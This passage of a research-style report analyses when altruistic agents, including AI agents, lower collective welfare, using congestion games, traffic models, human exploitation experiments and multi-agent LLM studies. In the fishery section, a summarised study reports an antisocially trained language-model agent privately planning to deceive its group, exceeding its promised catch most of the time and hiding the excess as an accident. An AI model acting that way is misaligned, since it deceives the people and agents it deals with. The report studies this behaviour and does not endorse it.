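The effect is smaller in congestion games with linear delays. *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) shows that the price of anarchy in these games rises only from 2.5 to 3 for a finite number of equally altruistic agents. A game with three agents shows where the extra delay comes from.

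Each agent has a main machine, whose delay is 1.9 times its load, and a helper machine, whose delay equals its load. An agent can run its job either on its own main and helper machines, or on the main machines of the other two agents and the helper of the next agent in the circle. Its delay is the sum of the delays on the machines it uses.

If all three agents use their own machines, each has a delay of 1.9 + 1 = 2.9, for a total of 8.7. If all three spread their jobs, every main machine carries two jobs, and each agent has a delay of 3.8 + 3.8 + 1 = 8.6, for a total of 25.8.

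Suppose one agent goes back to its own machines. The other two are still using its main machine, so that machine carries three jobs and has a delay of 5.7. Its helper carries two jobs and has a delay of 2. The agent's own delay falls from 8.6 to 7.7, but the others' combined delay rises by 1, so the total rises by 0.1. A self-interested agent would move back because its own delay falls, while an altruist would stay because the total rises.

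| Agents that have returned to their own machines | Total delay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8 |
| 1 | 25.9 |
| 2 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 8.7 |

The altruists are stuck at almost three times the minimum because the first move away makes things very slightly worse. Self-interested agents make that move, which gives the others even more reason to follow. But if one altruist moved by mistake and another agent reacted before it moved back, the whole group would escape.

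Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) explain the general pattern similarly in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*. An altruist takes into account everyone its move would affect, which can be many agents, so it is content to stay in more arrangements than a self-interested agent would be. Some of these extra equilibria are bad, but others may be better than any that self-interested agents could sustain.

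*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) shows that as agents go from self-interested to fully altruistic, the worst-case cost of the best equilibrium falls from about 1.58 times the minimum to the minimum itself. The paper also considers agents that give others more weight than themselves. If agents care only about others, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

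Guarantees are weaker when altruists and self-interested agents mix. For a population containing both, Chen and colleagues' formula for unequal altruism gives an upper bound of 7 on the price of anarchy, and the 2013 paper lowers it to 4. These upper bounds do not prove that a mixed group does worse than a uniform one. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, found that games with altruists often have no equilibrium in which every agent makes a definite choice, so the outcome may never settle. With linear delays, such an equilibrium does exist, even if agents differ in altruism.

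### Where altruism helps and where it changes nothing

If each agent chooses just one resource, and all agents choose from the same set, altruism improves the worst case. With linear delays and the same altruism level α for every agent, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Altruists cannot get stuck here as they do with three agents and six machines. If a better arrangement exists, moving one agent from an overloaded machine to an underused one improves the outcome, so no agent has to make things worse first.

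This improvement depends on each agent settling on one machine. Chen and colleagues showed that if agents choose at random, some equilibria have an average total delay close to twice the minimum, however altruistic the agents are.

Altruism does not change the worst case in valid utility games. In these games, total welfare depends only on which resources the agents cover together, each extra resource adds no more than it would have added to a smaller set, and every agent earns at least what it contributes. Chen and colleagues proved that the best outcome can be up to twice as good as the worst equilibrium, whatever the agents' levels of altruism.

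Their example has two agents and two sites. Agent 1 can cover either site, and agent 2 can cover site 1 or do nothing. Total welfare is the number of sites covered. If agent 1 covers site 1 and agent 2 does nothing, the total is 1. It would be 2 if agent 1 moved to site 2 and agent 2 covered site 1. But if only one of them switches, the total stays at 1, because either site 1 is left uncovered or both agents cover it. Neither switch raises anyone's payoff, so an altruist has no more reason to make it than a self-interested agent does.

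### Worst cases over a class and changes in one game

Milchtaich points out that the price of anarchy describes the worst game in a whole class, and that the worst game may be a different one at each level of altruism. A rise from 2.5 to 3 therefore does not mean that a typical system gets 20% worse. In the example with six machines, the delay on the main machines has to be 1 + α times the load to reach the highest possible ratio for a given α, so the worst game is different for each α.

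Within one game, by contrast, the change can be sudden. When the main machines' delay is 1.9 times the load, the best arrangement is the only equilibrium in definite choices as long as α is below 0.9. At 0.9, the bad equilibrium appears and the price of anarchy jumps from 1 to almost 3. A developer who tested these agents at α = 0.5 would find no problem, but couldn't infer from that how they would perform at α = 1.

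Giving all agents the same options does not prevent such jumps. In Milchtaich's example, two agents choose among the same four sets of resources. Self-interested agents always reach the minimum total cost of 15. When r is 0.75 or more, the agents can also get stuck at 16.

His 2021 paper identifies several kinds of congestion game in which raising the shared level of altruism is safe. One kind has agents of equal size that cannot split their jobs. More altruism never increases total cost in these games, and full altruists always reach the minimum, if two conditions hold. The first is that the group can get from any arrangement to any other by changing one agent's choice at a time, without moving the load on any resource away from its final level. The second is that marginal costs never fall as load rises. The machines in the three-agent example fail the first condition because the first agent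 to return raises the load on its own main machine, which should end up with less.

On a road or computer network with one origin and one destination, the condition holds if every route has a link that no other route uses. It also holds for the four-link network of Braess's paradox with its connecting link, and for any of these networks joined end to end. It can fail on a network with two stages and a direct bypass. In Milchtaich's example of such a network, two full altruists can remain at a total cost of 8 when 7 is possible.

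Large agents that can split their load among several routes are safer. With linear delays, increasing the r that all agents share never raises total cost, and the upper limit on the price of anarchy, 1/(1 + r) + 1/2, falls from 1.5 to 1 as r goes from 0 to 1. In one example, three agents each send traffic both ways around a ring. Total cost is 9.69 when they are self-interested and reaches the minimum of 9 once each gives the others' costs a third of the weight it gives its own.

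The danger also shrinks as the number of agents grows. Meir and Parkes, in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?*, studied marginal-cost tolls, which make agents choose as altruists would. With few agents, these tolls can leave bad equilibria alongside the best one, even if delays are linear, but with many agents every equilibrium is close to optimal. This result assumes that everyone responds to the tolls, so it doesn't apply when only some agents are altruists.

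## Who bears the loss, and whose welfare is counted

A 20% fall in average welfare can be spread unevenly. In nearly all the examples of harm so far, the cooperative agents bear the entire loss, while the self-interested agents do as well as before or better. Whether the outcome is harmful therefore depends partly on whether we count the cooperative agents' payoffs.

### How the loss divides

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 21, 1, 22 and 20, everyone earns 20 in the all-selfish baseline. At the fragile equilibrium where 17/36 of agents yield, a taker earns 20.94, about 5% more than the baseline, and a yielder earns 10.44, about 48% less. A taker cannot lose from other agents' yielding in this game, because it earns 22 against a yielder and only 20 against another taker.

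The table shows the same split for other examples. Higher numbers are better in the first four rows and worse in the last four.

| Example | Baseline, each agent | Self-interested agents | Cooperative agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 60% altruists who all yield (payoff) | 20 | 21.2 | 13 |
| Stag hunt, 30% altruists who yield (payoff) | 5 | 5.3 | 3 |
| Unused slot, 90% unconditional yielders (payoff) | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
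| Two-day credit budget, one agent that tops up the other (benefit) | 6 | 6.17 | 5.58 |
| Shared equipment, 20% altruists (loss) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Three links, slow link at 1.9 (delay) | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Five links, bypass at 2.9 (delay) | 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Links A to E, 3 of 45 units altruistic (delay) | 55 | 54 | 71 |

On a network where everyone may use every route, a cooperative driver is never faster than a self-interested one. *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads* (2019) proves that any route without self-interested drivers is at least as slow as the routes they use, because they always take the fastest route.

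Each cooperative agent can lose much more than the average shows. When altruists make up 10% of the traffic on the three links, total delay rises by only 9%, but each altruist's delay rises by 90%. At the limit Brown derived for linear delays and an even split, the altruists' delay doubles, which raises the average delay by 50%. If delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, the altruists' delay can be five times the baseline.

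Limiting the delay each agent will accept can contain this loss. In the model of *Altruistic Autonomy* (2018), an altruistic user accepts a delay only up to a fixed multiple of the shortest one available. With a limit of 1.5, altruists on the three links would refuse the slow link, and total delay would stay at its baseline. On the five links, they would still take the bypass, because it takes only 1.45 times as long as the alternative.

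### Why self-interested drivers are protected on series-parallel networks

The pattern in the traffic examples follows from the lemma of Sekar and colleagues that Brown's limit relies on. In a series-parallel network where both kinds of driver can use every route, the self-interested drivers' total delay in the mixed population is never higher than it would be if every driver were selfish.

The proof compares the all-selfish baseline with a mixed population that has the same total traffic. On a series-parallel network, at least one route that drivers use in the baseline has no link that is busier in the mixed population. Every route in use in the baseline has the same delay, say 55 minutes, so this route still takes at most 55 minutes in the mixed population. Self-interested drivers can choose it, and they only choose another route if it is at least as fast.

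This argument doesn't require the other drivers to be altruistic. Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, proved a broader version that holds whatever the other drivers do, even if they are trying to cause delays. On a series-parallel network, self-interested drivers do no worse than they would if everyone else were self-interested and had the same routes. The fact that they do no worse therefore isn't evidence that the other drivers' cooperation helps.

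The broader version also covers the three-link network, where altruists have fewer routes than self-interested drivers. If everyone could use all three links, the delay would be 1, so the self-interested drivers' delay can never exceed 1.

### When self-interested agents lose too

The guarantee weakens on networks that are not series-parallel. Meir and Parkes give a construction on the network of Braess's paradox, which has two short routes and a connecting link that allows a longer route through part of each. Suppose one unit of traffic crosses, each short route has one link with a delay equal to its load, and all other links take no time. Self-interested drivers split evenly, for a delay of 0.5 each. If half of them are replaced by drivers who mistakenly see the longer route as free, those drivers use both links with delays. The remaining self-interested drivers, still split evenly, then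 have a delay of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, 50% more than before.

The drivers who cause this are mistaken rather than altruistic, because altruists would count the delay they cause on both slow links and avoid the longer route. The construction shows that the network does not protect self-interested drivers, but it is not an example of altruism harming them. It is more relevant to agents that follow a badly chosen rule for being considerate.

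Altruists can harm self-interested agents who have fewer options, even while total welfare improves. Suppose one unit of self-interested drivers can use only road A, where the delay is 3 + x, and a second unit can use either A or road B, where the delay is 4x, with x being the traffic on each road. If the second group is also self-interested, all of its drivers take B, and everyone has a delay of 4. If it is altruistic, 30% of its drivers move to A, because extra traffic initially adds to total delay at a rate of 8 on B but only 5 on A. The delay then falls to 2.8 on B and rises to 4.3 on A. Total delay falls by about 6%, but the drivers confined to A are delayed 7.5% longer. The altruists gain as a group, with their average delay falling from 4 to 3.25.

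Everyone can lose if yielding draws users away from a service that works better when more people use it. Suppose ten units of jobs share a server whose delay equals its load. Nine of the units can instead join a pooled run that starts sooner when more jobs join, with a delay of 8 − p/2 when p units are in the pool. The remaining unit belongs to agents that cannot use the pool but can send their jobs to a night queue with a delay of 11.

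If all agents are self-interested, six units use the server and four use the pool, each with a delay of 6. If the agents barred from the pool are altruists, they treat the server's delay as 12 and move to the night queue. Other users then leave the pool for the less busy server. Their departure slows the pool, so more users leave it. The system settles with seven units on the server and two in the pool, all with a delay of 7. Delay rises by 17% for the self-interested users and from 6 to 11 for the altruists, and total delay rises by 23%. A similar effect in transport economics is the Downs–Thomson paradox, in which extra road space attracts passengers from trains, which then run less often.

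Self-interested agents can also lose when unconditional givers undermine reciprocity. In the earlier example of repeated giving, self-interested agents earn 1 a round until givers exceed four ninths of the population. With 45% givers, each self-interested agent receives a gift worth 2 only when it meets a giver, so it earns 0.9 a round, 10% less than before. Each giver loses 0.1 a round. Once givers pass 50%, self-interested agents earn more than 1 a round.

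The last three examples are calculations from simple models, not published findings. In one published simulation, self-interested people do lose, but to agents that cooperate only with one another. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, replaced some of 1,000 simulated drivers on two parallel roads with a centrally directed fleet. When a small fleet minimised only its own vehicles' travel time, its trips became faster and the human drivers' trips became slower. The lemma does not rule this out, because the simulated people had fixed preferences between the roads and did not always take the faster one.

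### The same outcome under different counts

An AI agent's loss usually falls on the person or firm it acts for. If a scheduling agent gives up its place on a server, its user waits longer. If a purchasing agent concedes too much, its client pays a higher price. A measure of total welfare that excludes the agents' payoffs because they are machines would therefore also exclude the people who depend on them.

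The stable outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the 60% of agents that are altruists all yield, shows how much the choice matters.

| What is counted | All-selfish baseline | Mixed population | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of all agents | 20 | 16.28 | −19% |
| Average payoff of self-interested agents | 20 | 21.2 | +6% |
| Average of all agents and lowest payoff, weighted equally | 20 | 14.64 | −27% |
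| Lowest payoff only | 20 | 13 | −35% |

If the agents act for 100 people, 60 of them lose 7 each and the other 40 gain 1.2 each, so the losses total 420 and the gains total 48. The outcome is an improvement only if a loss to a cooperative agent's client counts for less than about 11% of an equal gain to someone else. Such a low weight would be hard to justify if the clients are members of the public who happened to choose a more considerate assistant.

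A lower weight is easier to defend when the delay does little harm. A background job that finishes at 4 a.m. instead of 3 a.m. may make no difference to its owner. Jamróz and colleagues make a similar point about vehicles carrying non-perishable goods, for which travel time may not matter. But on the three links and the five links, the self-interested agents gain nothing, so no choice of weights makes the altruists' sacrifice worthwhile, and at best their loss is too small to matter.

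Giving extra weight to the worst off can also turn an improvement into a loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 6 and 2, everyone earns 2 in the baseline. If 10% of agents are altruists, they yield and earn 1.2, while the others earn 2.4. The average payoff rises by 14%, to 2.28. But welfare falls by 13%, to 1.74, under the rule that weights the average and the lowest payoff equally. A developer who cares about the worst off could object to altruistic agents even where the theorem about hill-shaped welfare guarantees that total welfare won't fall.

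### When agents leave themselves out of the count

The choice of whose welfare to count matters more when it is built into the agents' own aim. Jamróz and colleagues call a fleet "altruistic" if it minimises only the human drivers' travel time and "social" if it minimises everyone's. A social fleet is therefore closer to what "altruist" means elsewhere in the theory, although a central operator directs it.

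In the simulations, both social and altruistic fleets usually made human drivers faster and their own vehicles slower. With a very large social fleet, human drivers and fleet vehicles both became faster. A large altruistic fleet left average travel time far above the lowest possible.

The next table shows how much travel times can differ under the two aims. The times are in minutes and are calculated from the study's delay formulas. The calculation assumes that 800 of the 1,000 vehicles belong to the fleet and that human drivers take the faster road, without the fixed preferences they have in the simulation.

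| Fleet's aim | Human drivers | Fleet vehicles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fleet, everyone self-interested | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Minimise everyone's travel time | 12.1 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Minimise human drivers' travel time only | 5.8 | 30.0 | 25.2 |

The fleet that ignores its own travel time sends all 800 vehicles down the longer road to keep the shorter one clear. The 200 human drivers save more than ten minutes each, but average travel time is 53% above the baseline. If the fleet vehicles are taxis, 800 passengers spend almost twice as long on the road. If they carry goods that can arrive at any time, the same policy might be reasonable. The fleet that counts everyone's time shortens trips for both groups compared with having no fleet, though it saves the human drivers less time than the first fleet does.

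## How people and AI agents respond to cooperative agents in experiments

Experiments can test whether people and AI agents respond to cooperative agents as assumed in the models. Evidence that others exploit a cooperative agent can be misread as altruistic perversity, which occurs only when total welfare falls below the all-selfish baseline. For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 6 and 2, self-interested agents exploit every yielder they meet, but total welfare still rises.

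The experiments with people have no all-selfish group because researchers cannot assign people to be selfish. But if a study reports its payoffs, we can calculate what self-interested players would have earned. Three studies of language models include groups in which researchers instructed every agent to pursue its own interests.

### People playing against cooperative machines

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) reported nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 people each played a game once for real money. Each participant's partner was either an anonymous person or an AI agent that the participant knew was meant to reason much as people do. The AI agent cooperated about as often as people had in the same game, so it did not always yield and was not strictly altruistic.

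In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Among second players, 75% chose the even split when the first player was a person, but only 34% did when it was an AI agent. Mistrust doesn't explain the gap, because 79% had expected a person to cooperate and 83% had expected the AI agent to.

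The other three games have the standard two-by-two form, with payoffs (R, S, T, P) of (70, 0, 100, 30) for the Prisoner's Dilemma, (70, 20, 100, 0) for Chicken and (100, 0, 50, 50) for the stag hunt. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the study's payoffs and cooperation rates, assuming for the Trust game that the AI agent moves first.

| Game (participants) | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Average payoff, all self-interested | Average payoff, two people | Average payoff, person and AI |
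|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player (403 in both roles) | 75% | 34% | 30 | 56 | 50 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (201) | 49% | 36% | 30 | 50 | 47 |
| Chicken (204) | 69% | 56% | 40 | 59 | 56 |
| Stag hunt (205) | 86% | 80% | 50 or 100 | 81 | 77 |

People took advantage of the AI agent in the first three games, but total welfare stayed well above the all-selfish baseline in all of them. The payoffs guaranteed this. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player who cooperates adds 40 points to the pair's total, whatever the other does. In the Trust game, a first player who cooperates raises the total from 60 to at least 100. The AI agent still averaged about 25 points as first player there, less than the 30 it would have had by ending every game at once.

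The stag hunt is the only one of the four games in which a lone cooperator lowers the total, from 100 to 50. But players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperator in this game, and people cooperated with the AI agent about as often as with a person (the difference was not statistically significant). The study therefore found exploitation only in games where it could not cause altruistic perversity. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a valley, such as the one with payoffs 21, 1, 22 and 20, players gain by exploiting a cooperator and a lone cooperator lowers the total, but none of the nine experiments used such a game.

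Replacing a person with an equally cooperative AI agent lowered the average payoff by about 11% in the Trust game and by 5% to 6% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, because the human partner became less cooperative. This comparison may matter more than the all-selfish one to developers whose agents will replace people, since people are often cooperative already.

In the last experiment, which had 326 participants, exploiting a partner changed how the pair divided its earnings but not the total. A player whose partner had just taken a risk for their benefit could either split four stars evenly, each worth $0.50, or keep them all. 43% of players split the stars with a human partner, compared with 22% with an AI partner. Players who kept all four felt less guilty when their partner was an AI than when it was a person.

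The tendency to exploit AI agents may depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with the AI agent and 66% with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were 42% and 41%. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. The large effect found in the United States was absent in Japan, though the Japanese sample was too small to rule out a modest tendency to exploit machines.

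In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 study, warns that if nobody lets autonomous cars join the traffic, they will cause jams of their own on the side roads. This would reduce total welfare, but it is a prediction she draws from experiments that involved points, not traffic.

The same worry applies to self-driving cars that always stop for pedestrians. Suppose stepping out in front of one saves a pedestrian ten seconds and delays everyone in the car and in the queue behind it by five seconds each. Total waiting time falls if only one person is delayed, but rises if more than two are. Pedestrians who know that the car will stop have no reason to check the queue, so a car that always yields would be most likely to do harm on a busy road.

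### Less giving way, higher earnings

An experiment with robot cars shows why a fall in cooperation doesn't prove a fall in welfare. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people steered small cars over the internet. In each of ten rounds, the two cars drove towards each other on a single road, and drivers earned more the sooner they reached the other end. A car that left the road to avoid a collision lost 75% of its speed, so each driver wanted the other to give way, as in the game of Chicken.

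Some cars braked automatically, which gave drivers time to work out who should go first. Others steered automatically, so both cars swerved at the last moment if neither driver had already done so. The pairs in the first two rows of results could not message each other, but those in the third could.

| | Manual driving | Automatic braking | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which one driver gave way | 35% | 49% | 5% |
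| Rounds that were part of turn-taking, no messages | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| Rounds that were part of turn-taking, with messages | 25% | 32% | 0% |

Automatic steering ended turn-taking, but drivers who had it earned more than manual drivers. Among pairs who could send messages, average earnings per round rose 17%, from $0.558 with manual driving to $0.654 with automatic steering. Those with automatic steering also earned more than the manual drivers who had learned to take turns.

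Automatic steering isn't a cooperative agent in the sense used here, since it applied to both cars and gave neither priority. It eliminated head-on crashes from the game, which removed most of the reason to give way. The baseline was also people driving manually, not an all-selfish group. Still, a researcher who had counted only how often drivers gave way would have concluded that the technology did harm.

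Automatic steering could lead to losses after it is removed. In a supplementary test, drivers who had it for five rounds and then lost it did not start giving way to each other, although crashes were possible again. In a follow-up with 120 pairs, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) again found that automatic steering improved performance and made people more self-interested (*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*).

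*Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* (Shirado, Hou and Jung, 2023) tested the effect of adding bots to networks in which people shared resources with their neighbours, using 496 people in 120 networks. Bots that returned whatever others shared with them did little to even out an unequal distribution. Bots that never shared anything raised collective welfare when they occupied a particular position in the network, because they offset the bargaining power that some people's positions gave them. This is one of the few experiments to compare cooperative and uncooperative machines in the same setting, and in that position the uncooperative ones did more good. However, it examined the balance of power among people and did not test what happens when a group of self-interested players takes what a generous bot leaves.

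*Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* found that people helped less in networks that included bots than in networks of only people, and that they rewarded helpful bots less than helpful people. This drop in helping probably lowers total welfare if the recipient gains more from help than the giver loses, but it does not lower welfare below that of a network in which nobody helps.

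### One changed agent in a five-agent fishery

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) reports the closest test of altruistic perversity among AI agents. It examines whether training a language model on descriptions of people who use AI changes how the model behaves. The researchers further trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads. One set of documents described people who use AI mainly to help others, and another described people who use it mainly to exploit others. The paper calls the resulting models prosocial and antisocial, and compares them with the original model.

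Five agents then shared a simulated lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they chose their catches privately and at the same time, saw what everyone had caught, and discussed what to do next. The remaining fish doubled before the next month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If each agent caught 10 tons, the 50 tons left would grow back to 100. Every agent, including the prosocial ones, had the task of maximising its own long-term income from fishing.

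| Group | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Five reference agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
| Four reference agents and one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 months |
| Four reference agents and one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 months |

Judging by their instructions, the five reference agents serve as an all-selfish baseline. Replacing one of them with a prosocial agent made almost no difference, and a single failure in 15 runs could easily be chance. The other agents had no opportunity to take advantage of the prosocial agent, because it caught 10 tons in the first month, as every reference agent did, and its catches stayed close to theirs afterwards.

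The agents told to maximise their own income had already found the sustainable catch, so a more cooperative agent could not improve on it. This also means these agents did not behave like the self-interested agents in the theory. An agent that cared only about its own catch and knew which month was the last would take as much as it could in that month, and groups of such agents tend to stop cooperating well before then.

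The antisocial agent took advantage of the others. It caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while each reference agent caught 10. In every run, it privately planned in the first month to mislead the group. When it made a promise about its next catch, it caught more than it had promised 82% of the time. In one run, where the lake collapsed in the fourth month, an agent called Luke caught 30 tons and agreed to a limit of 10. It then planned to catch 12 because the group could mistake such a small excess for an accident.

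The agent that took too much caused the loss in that run, not the agents that held back. A group of five antisocial agents emptied the lake after about a month, but with four restrained agents in the group, it lasted more than three times as long. By this comparison, the more cooperative agents helped, even though one agent exploited them. However, the antisocial agents are a poor stand-in for self-interested ones because they had learned to expect exploitation and were often deceptive.

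The all-prosocial groups are harder to interpret. They failed in 9 of 15 runs, while the reference groups never failed. Too much yielding is an unlikely cause, because a lake runs out of fish when its users catch too much. The extra training may have damaged other abilities, since the trained models sometimes wrote document-like text or broke the simulation's format. Further training reduced this problem but did not remove it. Agents trained on the paper's neutral documents, which describe people pursuing their own legitimate goals, would make a fairer baseline. There were also only five reference runs, and the 15 prosocial runs came from three trained copies of the model.

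Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Replacing one agent had similar effects, but the reference group collapsed in half of its runs. The good baseline in the first experiment therefore depended on the model and does not generalize to all fisheries with self-interested AI agents.

A separate test shows that prosocial training can make a model keep giving to a player known to exploit others. Each model had $10 and could send part of it to another player, who would receive three times that amount and could return some. After reading that this player had exploited others in ten earlier exchanges, the prosocial models still sent $4.30 on average, while the antisocial models sent almost nothing. Giving to an exploiter still raises the two players' combined total in this game, because the amount sent is tripled. The same habit could lower the total in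 a game where a lone cooperator loses more than the other player gains.

### Groups with different shares of cooperative agents

Varying the number of cooperative agents is more informative than replacing one. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared groups that were all altruistic, half altruistic or all selfish. The agents fished from a shared lake, voted on rules and could punish one another. Each had to eat a fixed amount every round, and starved if its savings ran out. "Altruistic" describes only the agents' starting beliefs, such as a wish to preserve the lake for future generations.

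When agents must eat to survive, restraint can harm them. In simulations with simple rule-based agents, all-altruistic groups lasted longest when fish grew back slowly. When fish grew back quickly, all-selfish groups outlasted all-altruistic ones, because altruists caught too little and starved even though the lake was well stocked. Half-altruistic groups did best in these conditions, whereas altruistic perversity would have made them do worse than all-selfish groups.

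Groups of language models showed part of this pattern. With fast growth, the smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish, and altruistic groups sometimes starved. Mixed groups were not consistently the best. Starting beliefs accounted for only about 2% of the variation in survival time, compared with 28% for the choice of model.

Survival is also an imperfect measure of total welfare. A run ended when the fish ran out or the first agent starved, so a group counted as a failure if one altruist starved, even if the others did well. Survival can therefore reveal serious harm to altruists, but not whether the group as a whole caught less.

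*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* varied the share of cooperative agents from none to all in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Three small commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote strategies as computer code, half from "Collective" instructions, which used words such as "altruistic", and half from "Selfish" ones. For each mixture, the researchers drew 200 random groups and recorded total welfare over 20 rounds, so the study has an all-Selfish baseline for every model.

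One of its three games is well suited to revealing harm. In each round, an agent either keeps 1 point or contributes it to prevent a disaster. If at least half the group contributes, everyone receives 2 points. If fewer contribute, the contributions are lost. The next table gives totals for one round with 64 agents, calculated from these rules.

| Contributors out of 64 | Total payoff | Change from nobody contributing |
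|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | none |
| 20 | 44 | −31% |
| 31 | 33 | −48% |
| 32 | 160 | +150% |
| 64 | 128 | +100% |

Unconditional contributors could thus cut total welfare almost in half if they fell just short of the threshold. An altruist in the strict sense would not contribute when the group could not reach the threshold, because it would see that its point made no difference.

Actual groups did best when about half the agents had Collective instructions. With more Collective agents, groups contributed too much and welfare fell. These groups fell short of the best possible outcome but still did better than they would have under general free-riding, since even a group in which everyone contributes earns twice the baseline. Groups with a Selfish majority did badly, and the larger ones did worse.

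When the study's simulated users copied more successful ones, only 9% of users in groups of 64 still used Collective instructions at the end, and welfare was 23% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. It would have been 24% if nobody had contributed, so these groups may have earned about 3% less than pure free-riders would. A few wasted contributions would explain this gap, but some came from Selfish strategies, which also contributed occasionally. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that cooperative agents cause harm.

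In another of the games, cooperation could not lower the group's total at any share of cooperative agents, because a contribution to the public fund always takes 1 point from the contributor and adds 2 to the group. Each gift in the donation game raises the total in the same way. Welfare fell as the share of agents with Collective instructions fell, except in Gemini's groups, which did well even when all the agents had Selfish instructions. They did well because their strategies still cooperated in most rounds, so telling a model to be selfish evidently does not guarantee a self-interested agent.

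Telling a model to cooperate doesn't guarantee that it will, either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's revenue by exchanging information, which the sender could do without losing anything. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the researchers automated the sharing, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work but often did not pass on what others needed. The study has no selfish baseline, and a self-interested agent in this game would have no preference about sharing anyway. Still, it shows that the number of agents told to cooperate may overstate how many will.

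### Over-use and crowding without altruists

Collective outcomes can also be poor when no agent is altruistic. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied groups of four agents that drew electricity from a shared reserve. All four were copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each had instructions to keep its own supply running, and the agents could not communicate with each other. The reserve refilled fastest when it was partly full, so drawing it down too far reduced every agent's later supply.

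All three models preserved the reserve as long as the group's demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that maximum, the groups requested an average of 1.21 times that maximum in the first 12 rounds. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest.

This is over-use by self-interested agents, so the experiment provides no evidence about altruism, but it is useful for setting the baseline. The researchers calculated that self-interested agents who gave reasonable weight to the future would have sustained the reserve. The language models depleted it as if they put most weight on the present. A theoretical baseline for an all-selfish population would therefore have been too optimistic here, and a designer who relied on it could blame cooperative agents for damage that selfish agents would also have done.

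In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once, such as a few charging points. When it could serve fewer than about half of them, groups of varied models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than simple agents that decided at random. With more capacity, the learning agents did better.

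If too many agents try to use the resource in this game, those that held back gain a point and those that tried lose one, so holding back is not a sacrifice. The simple agents also had a built-in advantage, because the chance that each would try was set to match the resource's capacity. The language models tested were older ones (GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, all from 2023 or earlier), but Johnson reports that larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did even worse in the same game.

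### Whether others take up what cooperative agents give up

The harm in the traffic models depends on self-interested drivers moving into the space that altruists leave. The experiments support this assumption only in part. In the Trust game, 66% of American players took the whole benefit when an AI agent made itself vulnerable, compared with 25% when a person did. In Japan the figures were 44% and 34%. The self-interested agents in the theory would take it every time. The players were also offered the benefit directly, whereas drivers and computing jobs must first detect that a road or server has become faster.

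For language models, the most direct evidence is in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, which recorded how each strategy responded to every possible history of the other players' choices in a short game. In the disaster game, many strategies offset the other players' choices, contributing after others had failed to and stopping once enough others were contributing. Even some Collective strategies did this, which was sensible because contributions beyond the threshold are wasted. In the public-fund game, strategies from the same models mostly reciprocated, contributing when others did and stopping when others stopped.

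The fishery in *Social Priors* couldn't test the assumption, because the prosocial agent took a full share. Suppose it had caught 5 tons a month instead of 10. Total welfare would fall if the other four agents didn't catch the fish it left. If they kept catching 10 tons each, 55 tons would remain and would double to more than the lake can hold, so the extra 5 tons would be wasted. The group would then catch 540 tons over a year instead of 600, or 10% less. If the other four each caught 11.25 tons a month, the total would stay at 600.

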